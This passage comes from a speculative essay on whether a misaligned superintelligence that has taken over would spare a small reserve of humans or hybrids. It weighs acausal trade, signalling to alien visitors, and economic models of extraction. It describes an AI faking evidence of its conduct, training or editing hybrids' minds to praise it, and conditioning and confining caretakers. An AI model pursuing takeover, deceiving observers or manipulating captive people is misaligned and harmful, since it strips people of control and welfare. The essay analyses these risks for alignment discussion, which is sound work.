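Matolcsi's plan is a form of acausal trade, in which two parties that never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. On one interpretation of quantum physics, chance events split the world into branches, one for each outcome. People may have kept control of their AI in some branches and lost it in others. Those who kept control could make paperclips in their own branch if they predicted that the paperclip-making AI in ours would spare somebody in return.

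Soares argued in an earlier essay that decision theory will not secure good treatment for people. An AI that follows functional decision theory cooperates when that yields more paperclips, not whenever the other party shares the theory. Somebody must therefore be able to reward it, and the reward must depend on what it really does. As Matolcsi summarises the essay, Soares shows that people can't get half the universe by offering less than half in return, and can't reward the AI with resources it gave them. Soares also thinks such an AI would ignore threats, since agents that give in to threats receive more of them. On that view, Nelson's plan to switch off disobedient copies might fail.

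Matolcsi accepts most of this and designed his offer around it. He asks for one planet and offers ten in return, which would come from worlds in which people won. AIs that refuse may still get a server, so that the arrangement isn't a threat.

In the discussion below Matolcsi's essay, Soares agrees that the question is whether anyone could offer enough, but doubts it for several reasons. The people most eager to save us would be near-copies of us in branches that separated from ours recently, but few of those branches may have succeeded. If success depended on 75 coin flips all landing the right way, the successful branches would have about one part in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> of the failed branches' weight. Soares estimates that the survivors would then struggle to obtain one star for the failed branches, even if they gave up all their matter. Survivors in branches that separated from ours long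 ago may be more common, but they would have many more doomed populations to rescue. Other AIs would also make competing offers. For example, one might offer the paperclip maker paperclips elsewhere in exchange for turning its last planet into staples.

Matolcsi doubts that success is so unlikely. A single quantum event a few decades ago could have changed which people were born. If one person's work on AI safety improves the odds of success by even one in 10 billion, success is far more likely than 75 coin flips all landing heads. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough to save a doomed world if they started 50 years back, but he thinks they probably wouldn't be enough if they started now. If he is right, the survivors would have more worlds to rescue.

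The Sun weighs about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> tons, while the habitat weighs only a million. If the survivors could buy one star with everything they owned, they could buy the habitat with less than one part in 10<sup>21</sup> of it. Soares's estimate is therefore a strong objection to asking for a star but a weak one to asking for a habitat, unless the survivors have an enormous number of other habitats to buy or other bidders want the same million tons.

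Matolcsi also considers the time an AI might lose by working around people on Earth. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach, about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If expanding aliens are competing for space, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million, and a rescue would then take far more resources. But the paperclip maker already has its factories and wouldn't need to slow down to go around a habitat near Mars.

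Even survivors who could keep the promise might decide not to. Wei Dai compares a promise made today to a child's vow to spend a future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the child would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi answers that an adult might well keep such a vow if it used up only one hundred-millionth of the fortune. A commenter argues that a young AI, not knowing whether people would keep the promise, would put the chance at one half and still accept the deal, because a one-half chance of ten planets is worth five planets.

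Another commenter points out that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own, in which young AIs gain nothing by sparing people. If AIs usually win, they will have far more resources for this than people will. Matolcsi replies that running the simulations takes far fewer resources than rewarding the AIs inside them. Some people would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas an AI with linear utility would never give up more than one planet to gain one. But an AI that doesn't care how many copies of itself exist would ignore both sets of simulations and consider only who is likely to reward it, and how much.

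Soares thinks a sale to ordinary aliens is more likely than any of these trades. The AI might scan people's brains before killing them and sell copies to a civilisation it meets later. This would give the paperclip maker a reason to keep records of the hybrids, but not to keep them alive.

### What a visitor could learn from the settlement

A simulator can see everything that happens in its simulation, and it can reward the AI for a result without caring what the result shows about the AI. A visitor from another star sees less, and it wants to know whether to trust the paperclip-making AI. It may not learn much about that from a living settlement.

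Suppose a trustworthy AI would gain 100 units from lasting trade with the visitor, while a treacherous one would gain 20 by cheating it once. Only the trustworthy AI would find it worthwhile to keep a reserve that uses up 50 units, so the visitor could tell the two apart by a reserve that large. Both would keep one that uses up a thousandth of a unit. Because the hybrids' settlement is small, a reserve for it is easy to justify on other grounds but nearly worthless as a signal. To show a visitor that it is trustworthy, the AI would have to give hybrids much more than they need to survive.

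The visitor could still learn a lot from the settlement's destruction. Suppose 99% of trustworthy AIs and half of treacherous ones spare their hybrids. A visitor that finds hybrids alive should roughly double its odds that the AI can be trusted. If it learns that the AI destroyed them for a million tons of material, it should divide those odds by 50. The AI would then keep hybrids to avoid looking dangerous.

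But the AI could also destroy the settlement and fake the evidence, either by showing visitors old recordings or by building a copy once it saw them coming. *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that civilisations may meet only at the edges of their territory, where neither can check what the other does deep inside. The settlement, near Mars, is at the centre of the AI's territory. If faking is easy, visitors will disregard all such evidence, and the AI gains nothing by keeping real hybrids. A wary AI might still keep them in case visitors could observe light that left the solar system long ago, which would be harder to fake.

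The visitor could question the hybrids, but the AI may have trained them to praise it. Hybrids are especially poor witnesses because an AI that can send signals through an implant might be able to change what its wearer remembers or how content they feel, and it could edit an uploaded mind directly. A visitor that knew this would trust people with no machine parts more.

The two AIs might not need witnesses. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. A visitor that could read the paperclip maker's plans would learn much more from them than from a habitat, and might find that the AI had spared hybrids only to impress visitors. But an AI that opens its mind to a stranger also exposes its weaknesses, and a more advanced visitor could fake what it reveals of its own mind.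 If both AIs refuse inspection for these reasons, outward behaviour becomes useful evidence again. However, a visitor strong enough to take everything might inspect the paperclip maker without its consent.

### Would hybrids earn the reward?

Judges may not care equally about every weaker mind. Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left humanity alone, fewer if it killed people during its takeover, and up to ten more if it improved life on Earth in ways that he and the inhabitants approved of. He would give two to an AI that permanently left some human population alive and free. He would also give two if the AI killed everyone physically but kept uploaded copies running, provided that the copies had experiences like the originals'. If the paperclip maker has destroyed everyone except the 100,000 hybrids, two planets is about the most it could expect from him.

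People with implants and the human members of a human–AI team would probably count as human on these terms. Uploads would count only if the judge was satisfied that they were conscious. A judge of this kind would reward the AI for how it treated a hybrid's human part, and the machine part would at best make no difference.

An alien judge might care instead about how an AI treats those who created it. Hybrids whose ancestors helped build the paperclip maker could count as its creators. Hybrids that the AI had bred or assembled after its takeover would not, because it would have created them. The judge might see these hybrids as equipment, particularly if the AI had trained them to want paperclips so that they would repair it loyally.

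Hybrids would have an advantage if the judge had once been like them. A civilisation that merged with its machines long ago might see more of its own past in a person with an implant than in an unmodified human. But no one has any evidence about how common such civilisations are, and they might equally regard Earth's hybrids as crude and uninteresting. A visitor concerned only with how the strong treat the weak wouldn't need to consider hybrids or humans, and might judge the AI by how it treats whales instead.

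Miller and Turchin ask their simulator to enhance people's minds so that those people can look for weaknesses in its plans. In effect, they are asking it to turn people into hybrids. Enhancement would make people more useful to the simulator, but each change could also make them less recognisable as the species a judge wanted spared.

The two reasons for a reserve therefore favour different occupants. For repairs, the AI wants hybrids who understand its machines, but ordinary people would usually do more for its reputation because their origins and testimony are harder to doubt. At Turchin's figure of ten tons per person, housing 1,000 unmodified people beside the hybrids would add 1% to the habitat's mass.

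## How large a reserve would follow, how long would it last, and what life would it allow?

Those 1,000 extra people would bring the habitat to 1.01 million tons, far less than the AI would leave under the formula for the best share. That share is six parts in 100 million. Turchin counts the Earth, at 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> tons, as about half of the easily available solid material in the inner solar system, so the share comes to about 700 trillion tons, enough for 70 trillion hybrids at ten tons each.

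A reserve can also consist of energy or whole galaxies. The AI might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches all of its light, but leave a gap so that some sunlight reaches others. If it spreads beyond the solar system, it could leave a star or a galaxy for others. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), an essay on how people might live under AIs they can't control, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion.

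| Reserve | Share | Physical size |
|---|---|---|
| The habitat near Mars | 8 parts in 10<sup>17</sup> of the solid material | 1 million tons |
| Space stations for all of humanity (Turchin's estimate) | Under 1 in 100 billion of the solid material | 100 billion tons |
| The Milky Way (Bostrom's suggestion) | 1 in 4 billion of the reachable galaxies | 1 galaxy |
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output | 170,000 trillion watts |
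| Best share in the worked example | 6.2 parts in 100 million of the Sun's output | 140 times the Earth's sunlight |
| The share Turchin asks for | 1 in a million of the Sun's output | 2,200 times the Earth's sunlight |

Turchin asks for a millionth of a galaxy, which would be 100,000 stars and 100,000 times what he thinks people need. In a proposed bargain between people, AIs and possible observers, he raises the request to a thousandth. Both figures are starting points for negotiation and do not follow from the hedging argument.

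The share in the worked example is large because of an invented input, k, the share at which hybrids reach about 63% of their best chance of a rescue. If the existing habitat were already enough to reach that level, the best reserve would be about 25 million tons, or 2.5 million hybrids. Substitutes that repair 99% of the AI's failures would reduce that reserve only to about 20 million tons. With the original k, the same substitutes cut the reserve by three-quarters. As long as the hybrids are harmless, a hedge that works on a small scale is therefore much harder for substitutes to displace.

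### Why a small cost is not a reason

Some people who want faster AI development say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares this to expecting money from the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. To let sunlight reach the Earth, an AI with a Dyson sphere would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Even if he spent his fortune at random in $77 amounts, it would run out after about 2 billion of them, and he could spend $77 on far more than 2 billion things.

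Yudkowsky is arguing against the appeal to size alone. He grants that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but his desire would explain the purchase far more than his fortune would. Similarly, an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to provide for them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping all of humanity alive would take about 800 gigawatts, or about five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

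The argument does not rule out a reserve if the AI has a positive reason for one, however weak, that outweighs what it gives up. Arnault might spend $77 on a smoke alarm without liking smoke alarms. But he would buy the cheapest one that worked, so Yudkowsky's point about the cookie still applies. A seller needs a buyer who can't get the same thing for less elsewhere.

Some readers of the same essay under another title, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, thought the comparison unfair. One imagined that Arnault had seized your company when it earned $77 a year and grown it into his fortune, and that you then asked him for that $77 a year as a pension. Asking to keep what you had seems more modest than asking for a gift, but an indifferent AI would lose the same output either way. The difference would matter only if the AI had picked up some human respect for prior ownership.

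Bostrom's proposal to preserve a galaxy for humans also depends on that galaxy being a small fraction of what the AI could use. He was considering an AI that follows hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the right act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that such an AI would turn all the matter it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure, and that everybody would die because human brains produce pleasure so inefficiently. Bostrom suggested letting the AI have everything except the Milky Way. He meant this as a compromise between morality and human interests, and the preserve would not protect the AI from anything.

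Bostrom pointed out that the AI could still achieve nearly all the good possible. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replied that the choice affects only the Milky Way, where perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> beings would live instead of 10<sup>45</sup> happier ones. He argued that pleasure in other galaxies doesn't reduce that loss, just as the survival of seven billion other people doesn't excuse a murder.

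An AI that values every paperclip equally would reason as Häggström does, because a galaxy's worth of paperclips is equally valuable to it however many other galaxies it has. The habitat's share of the AI's resources matters to the hedge for a different reason. If hybrids could restore everything the AI owns, the value of a rescue would grow with the AI's property, while the habitat's mass would stay at a million tons.

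Yudkowsky also doubts that an easygoing AI would stay easygoing. It might find that building an ambitious AI to serve it takes the least effort. Even if only one of the hundred parts of an AI's goal can always use a little more energy, that is enough to make enclosing the Sun worthwhile. An AI with bounded utility is the easiest to persuade to keep a reserve, but a single unbounded part of its goal would make it value every ton of matter.

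### The smallest reserve that would work

In the counter-letter that would keep only a genetically viable population, that population is a few thousand people in a rotating space habitat. For a hedge, the minimum would probably depend on skills rather than genetics, since the AI could freeze eggs and sperm. Suppose restarting a sealed factory takes 100 trades, and the settlement trains ten people in each so that one accident can't wipe out a trade. If these 1,000 specialists are a tenth of the population, with the rest including children, old people and food growers, the settlement needs 10,000 members. Hybrids might manage with fewer because software could supply a trade that nobody had learned, but if that software failed, they would lose many trades at once.

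The AI would also have to choose how many habitats to build. Suppose each habitat has a 50% chance of surviving whatever stops the AI. If ten habitats survive or fail independently, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one survives. If half the danger instead comes from events that destroy every habitat together, that chance is only about 75%, and adding more habitats of the same kind won't raise it.

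In A. Nobody's picture of human caretakers, the AI controls births and keeps the population to a minimum because each extra person uses resources and makes monitoring harder. Controlling births would be important in any reserve meant to last. If the 100,000 hybrids increased by 1% a year, they would number 2 billion after 1,000 years and use up even the 700 trillion tons after about 2,050 years. For uploaded minds, the AI would have to control copying, which can be much faster than having children.

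The author A. Nobody considers birth control the arrangement's greatest weakness. The desire for children is strong, and forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy caused lasting discontent. The AI could award permission by lottery or for good service, but those it turned down might resent those it chose. Drugs that suppressed the desire might also damage the ability to solve problems, which is the caretakers' only use.

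### Freedom and confinement

The AI wants hybrids who can act independently in an emergency but can't oppose it at other times. An example using the earlier figures, a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure and a rescue that recovers half of the goal, shows how it might choose.

| How the hybrids live | Chance they can restore the AI | Added chance that they ruin it | Net gain in expected success (parts in a million) |
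|---|---|---|---|
| Sedated and under guard | 0.1% | None | 0.05 |
| Free to think and teach, but not to travel or build | 3% | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 |
| Free in every respect | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | −5 |

In this example, the AI does best by letting hybrids think freely while limiting their reach. If complete freedom added a danger of only 1 in a million, its net gain would be 4, and the AI would prefer it. The figures are invented, but they show that a hedge doesn't automatically favour the tightest confinement. Freedom of thought is also easier to allow than freedom of movement, because hybrids who disagree with the AI can't harm it much without ships or a chip factory.

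A. Nobody also expects the AI to control the caretakers' minds. They would grow up in a "Garden of Eden 2.0" without forbidden fruit, because they would know of no other way to live. They would be comfortable, afraid of the unknown and convinced that life without the AI meant chaos. The essay prefers this upbringing to genetic changes, which might produce people who obey but can't improvise.

Caretakers who had learned to dread the unfamiliar might be badly prepared for the day the AI needed them. If its machines all stopped, the caretakers would have to work in completely unfamiliar conditions. A. Nobody also warns that after a blackout some would start to think independently and realise that the AI wasn't all-powerful. The conditioning would then start to fail just when the AI could no longer renew it. Editing hybrids' minds directly would have the same drawback, because hybrids left with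 no doubts would be unlikely to notice the AI's mistakes.

### Lives not worth living

A shortage of resources is unlikely to make life in a reserve bad. If each hybrid used 10 kilowatts, a hundred times what a body needs, all 100,000 would use less than 3 parts in 10<sup>18</sup> of the Sun's output. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence willing to keep people at all could make their lives about as good as their share of resources allows. But nobody inside a small reserve could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs outside, and in the far future, when energy runs short everywhere, a small share would run out sooner.

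The same essay gives a reason not to expect cruelty. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of extracting something useful from them, whereas a mature AI has no use for people. This argument doesn't cover hybrids kept as a hedge, because the AI would be using them. An AI that wants reliable rescuers might frighten them with realistic drills, punish those who fail, or put thousands of uploaded copies through simulated disasters. It would avoid causing suffering only where suffering made them worse at their job.

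A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay worries that an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting the weak could have another trillionth devoted to enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising arbitrary power. The commenter might prefer that such an AI kill everyone, and wants people who argue for survival to also mention "s-risks", the risks of outcomes worse than death. A paperclip maker with no feelings about hybrids avoids this problem, but it could still keep hybrids alive whether or not they found their lives worth living. A reserve that forbade suicide because it needed its specialists would be worse for some of its members than being turned into paperclips.

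Turchin quotes a Reddit user who suggests that an AI might treat people the way people treat wildlife, livestock, working animals or pets. Wildlife has the most freedom but no protection when it causes trouble. The caretakers in A. Nobody's essay most resemble working dogs, whose owners look after them well but choose their mates and rarely consider what they want.

### How long the reserve would last

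A hedge is less durable than care. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even slight regard for people would last indefinitely if AIs can prevent their values from drifting. A hedge depends on estimates, which the AI should revise whenever it learns something, so an AI with a stable goal could still abandon the hedge once it builds a better repair robot.

Suppose that in each century there is a 3% chance that a better substitute for hybrids appears, a 2% chance that the AI's goals change in a way that makes hybrids useless, and a 1% chance that it urgently needs their resources. The reserve would then have a 50% chance of lasting about 1,100 years and about a 1 in 500 chance of lasting 10,000. If instead the total risk halves every century as the AI becomes more stable, the reserve has an 88% chance of lasting forever. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic, and the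 difference matters far more to hybrids than the exact size of their habitat.

An AI's growing demand for resources could make a reserve either more or less secure. Turchin argues that the Earth becomes relatively less valuable to an AI as it gathers more resources elsewhere. But *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and an AI needs that mass for computing. If an AI took the Sun apart, the sunlight would end altogether, so a gap in a Dyson sphere would not help. The habitat could survive this more easily than a planet. Fusing about 50 kilograms of hydrogen a year would supply its hybrids with 10 kilowatts each, while replacing the Earth's sunlight would take more than eight million tons a year.

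Expansion also shrinks the share of the AI's property that hybrids can protect. A settlement near Mars can do little to protect factories around another star, and those factories may be able to restart the ones at home. The hedge would be most useful while everything the AI owns is in one solar system.

Competition among AIs could end the reserve sooner. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes several AIs in an industrial race that they can't coordinate to stop, where any AI that kept people alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. A dominant AI has no such rivals, but if it is a coalition, it could split. Each member might then decide to take a million tons it had ignored for centuries before the others did.

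The AI would gain from promising not to carry out the conversion if the hybrids could believe it. Hybrids who expected conversion within a century would have little reason to train their children to repair the AI, and good reason to plan an escape. The AI could rewrite its own code to rule out conversion, but the hybrids probably couldn't check the code, and an AI that can rewrite its code once can usually do so again. It could give them a weapon to retaliate with if it broke the promise, but this would increase the danger from hybrids that it was trying to limit. A binding promise would also stop the AI from switching to a better substitute for the hybrids later.

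### Could trade take over?

If hybrids lost their value as a hedge, they might still survive by producing something the AI wants. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a misaligned superintelligence would often not take everything. In the model, the AI maximises paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. If people can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's advantages from the model one at a time.

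When nobody can punish the AI but equally strong rivals exist nearby, people can flee from a thief. Each AI therefore takes only part of what they make, so that they stay. When there is no rival either, the AI has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. Since it can collect from people for as long as they produce, it loses by discouraging them. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything now, s what it can take in each later period from people who have lost heart, T what it gets in each period by taxing them moderately, and δ the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. It prefers taxes if

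δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes people as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. The same calculation applies if the AI enslaves people. A patient owner would give them food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract.

In the hardest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to make more zinc than they need for themselves, which leaves no surplus for the AI to take. If the AI is patient enough, it pays in advance for zinc that they will deliver later. People deliver the zinc because the AI can seize what they have if they default.

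Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. By definition, the hybrids can't credibly sanction the paperclip maker. They probably can't flee it either, although uploaded hybrids, unlike people with bodies, could in principle escape by radio to a distant offshoot. If they can't escape, only the AI's patience would protect them from the worst outcome.

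Thompson therefore warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire by making powerful AIs grab what they can. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from one and is more willing to accept a deal. Both could be right, because Thompson is discussing an AI that already has power, while *Notes* is discussing one that is deciding whether to seek it.

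However, patience protects hybrids only if nobody else can use their resources better. Suppose that after seizing the mine the AI installs machines that yield 60 in each later period. Then s is 60, more than the 40 it would get from taxes, so it seizes the mine however patient it is. Thompson answers that, because of comparative advantage, the AI might leave zinc production to people even if it is better at it, since its time is worth more on interstellar engineering.

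Yudkowsky accepts the economics but not the conclusion. In his example, Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania, yet trade cuts the work needed to supply Freedonia from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania from 50 to 45. In this arithmetic, the workers continue to exist regardless. It doesn't show that their output is worth more than the land and food they need. When motor vehicles replaced horses, the horses' work was no longer worth what it took to keep them. A self-sufficient paperclip maker would compare the habitat's output with that of a factory made from the same million tons, and the factory's output would almost certainly be worth more to it.

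The hedge looks more like Thompson's trade on credit. The AI can't steal a future rescue in advance, so it maintains the habitat in exchange for one. But Thompson's borrowers keep their promises because the AI can punish them, and an AI that has stopped working can't punish anyone. The AI therefore has a reason to extend credit for an ordinary delivery, such as zinc, but much less reason to extend it for its own rescue.

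Thompson briefly considers an AI that wants nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them but could still ruin their surroundings, and Thompson suggests that they might pay it to stop. But hybrids could pay only with something the AI valued, and the case assumes that it already has everything.

### Slight goodwill

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if mature AIs have no use for people's work, people's survival depends on whether the AIs care about them at all. It considers it likely that people will survive, and may live well, but will never again control more than a sliver of the available resources. Learning from human writing, or partly successful attempts to instil good values, might leave AIs caring about people roughly as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People would probably spare the octopuses if doing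 so took few resources and was completely safe. The essay counts every mind, biological or not, that develops out of present civilisation as part of humanity, so hybrids would qualify.

An AI that cares only a little about people may not keep them alive. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI willing to spend $1 on a person's survival while it dismantles the Earth. Air, food and shelter would then be expensive manufactured goods, and a dollar wouldn't buy them. If hybrids already lived in a working habitat, sparing them would mainly mean not using the habitat's materials for something else, so a weaker preference would be enough.

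Goodwill and the hybrids' value as a hedge can also be enough together to make the AI spare them, even if neither would be enough alone. For example, if the habitat's materials are worth 1 unit to the AI, and it values the hybrids' welfare at 0.6 and the protection they provide at 0.6, it spares them because the total is 1.2. If a new repair robot then reduced the value of that protection to 0.3, the total would fall to 0.9, and the AI would convert the habitat.

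A stingy AI with some goodwill could also satisfy it without keeping anybody alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* concedes, in a reply to a reader, that such an AI might not even upload people, and might later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve a future for humanity, but it would not save the 100,000 hybrids near Mars.
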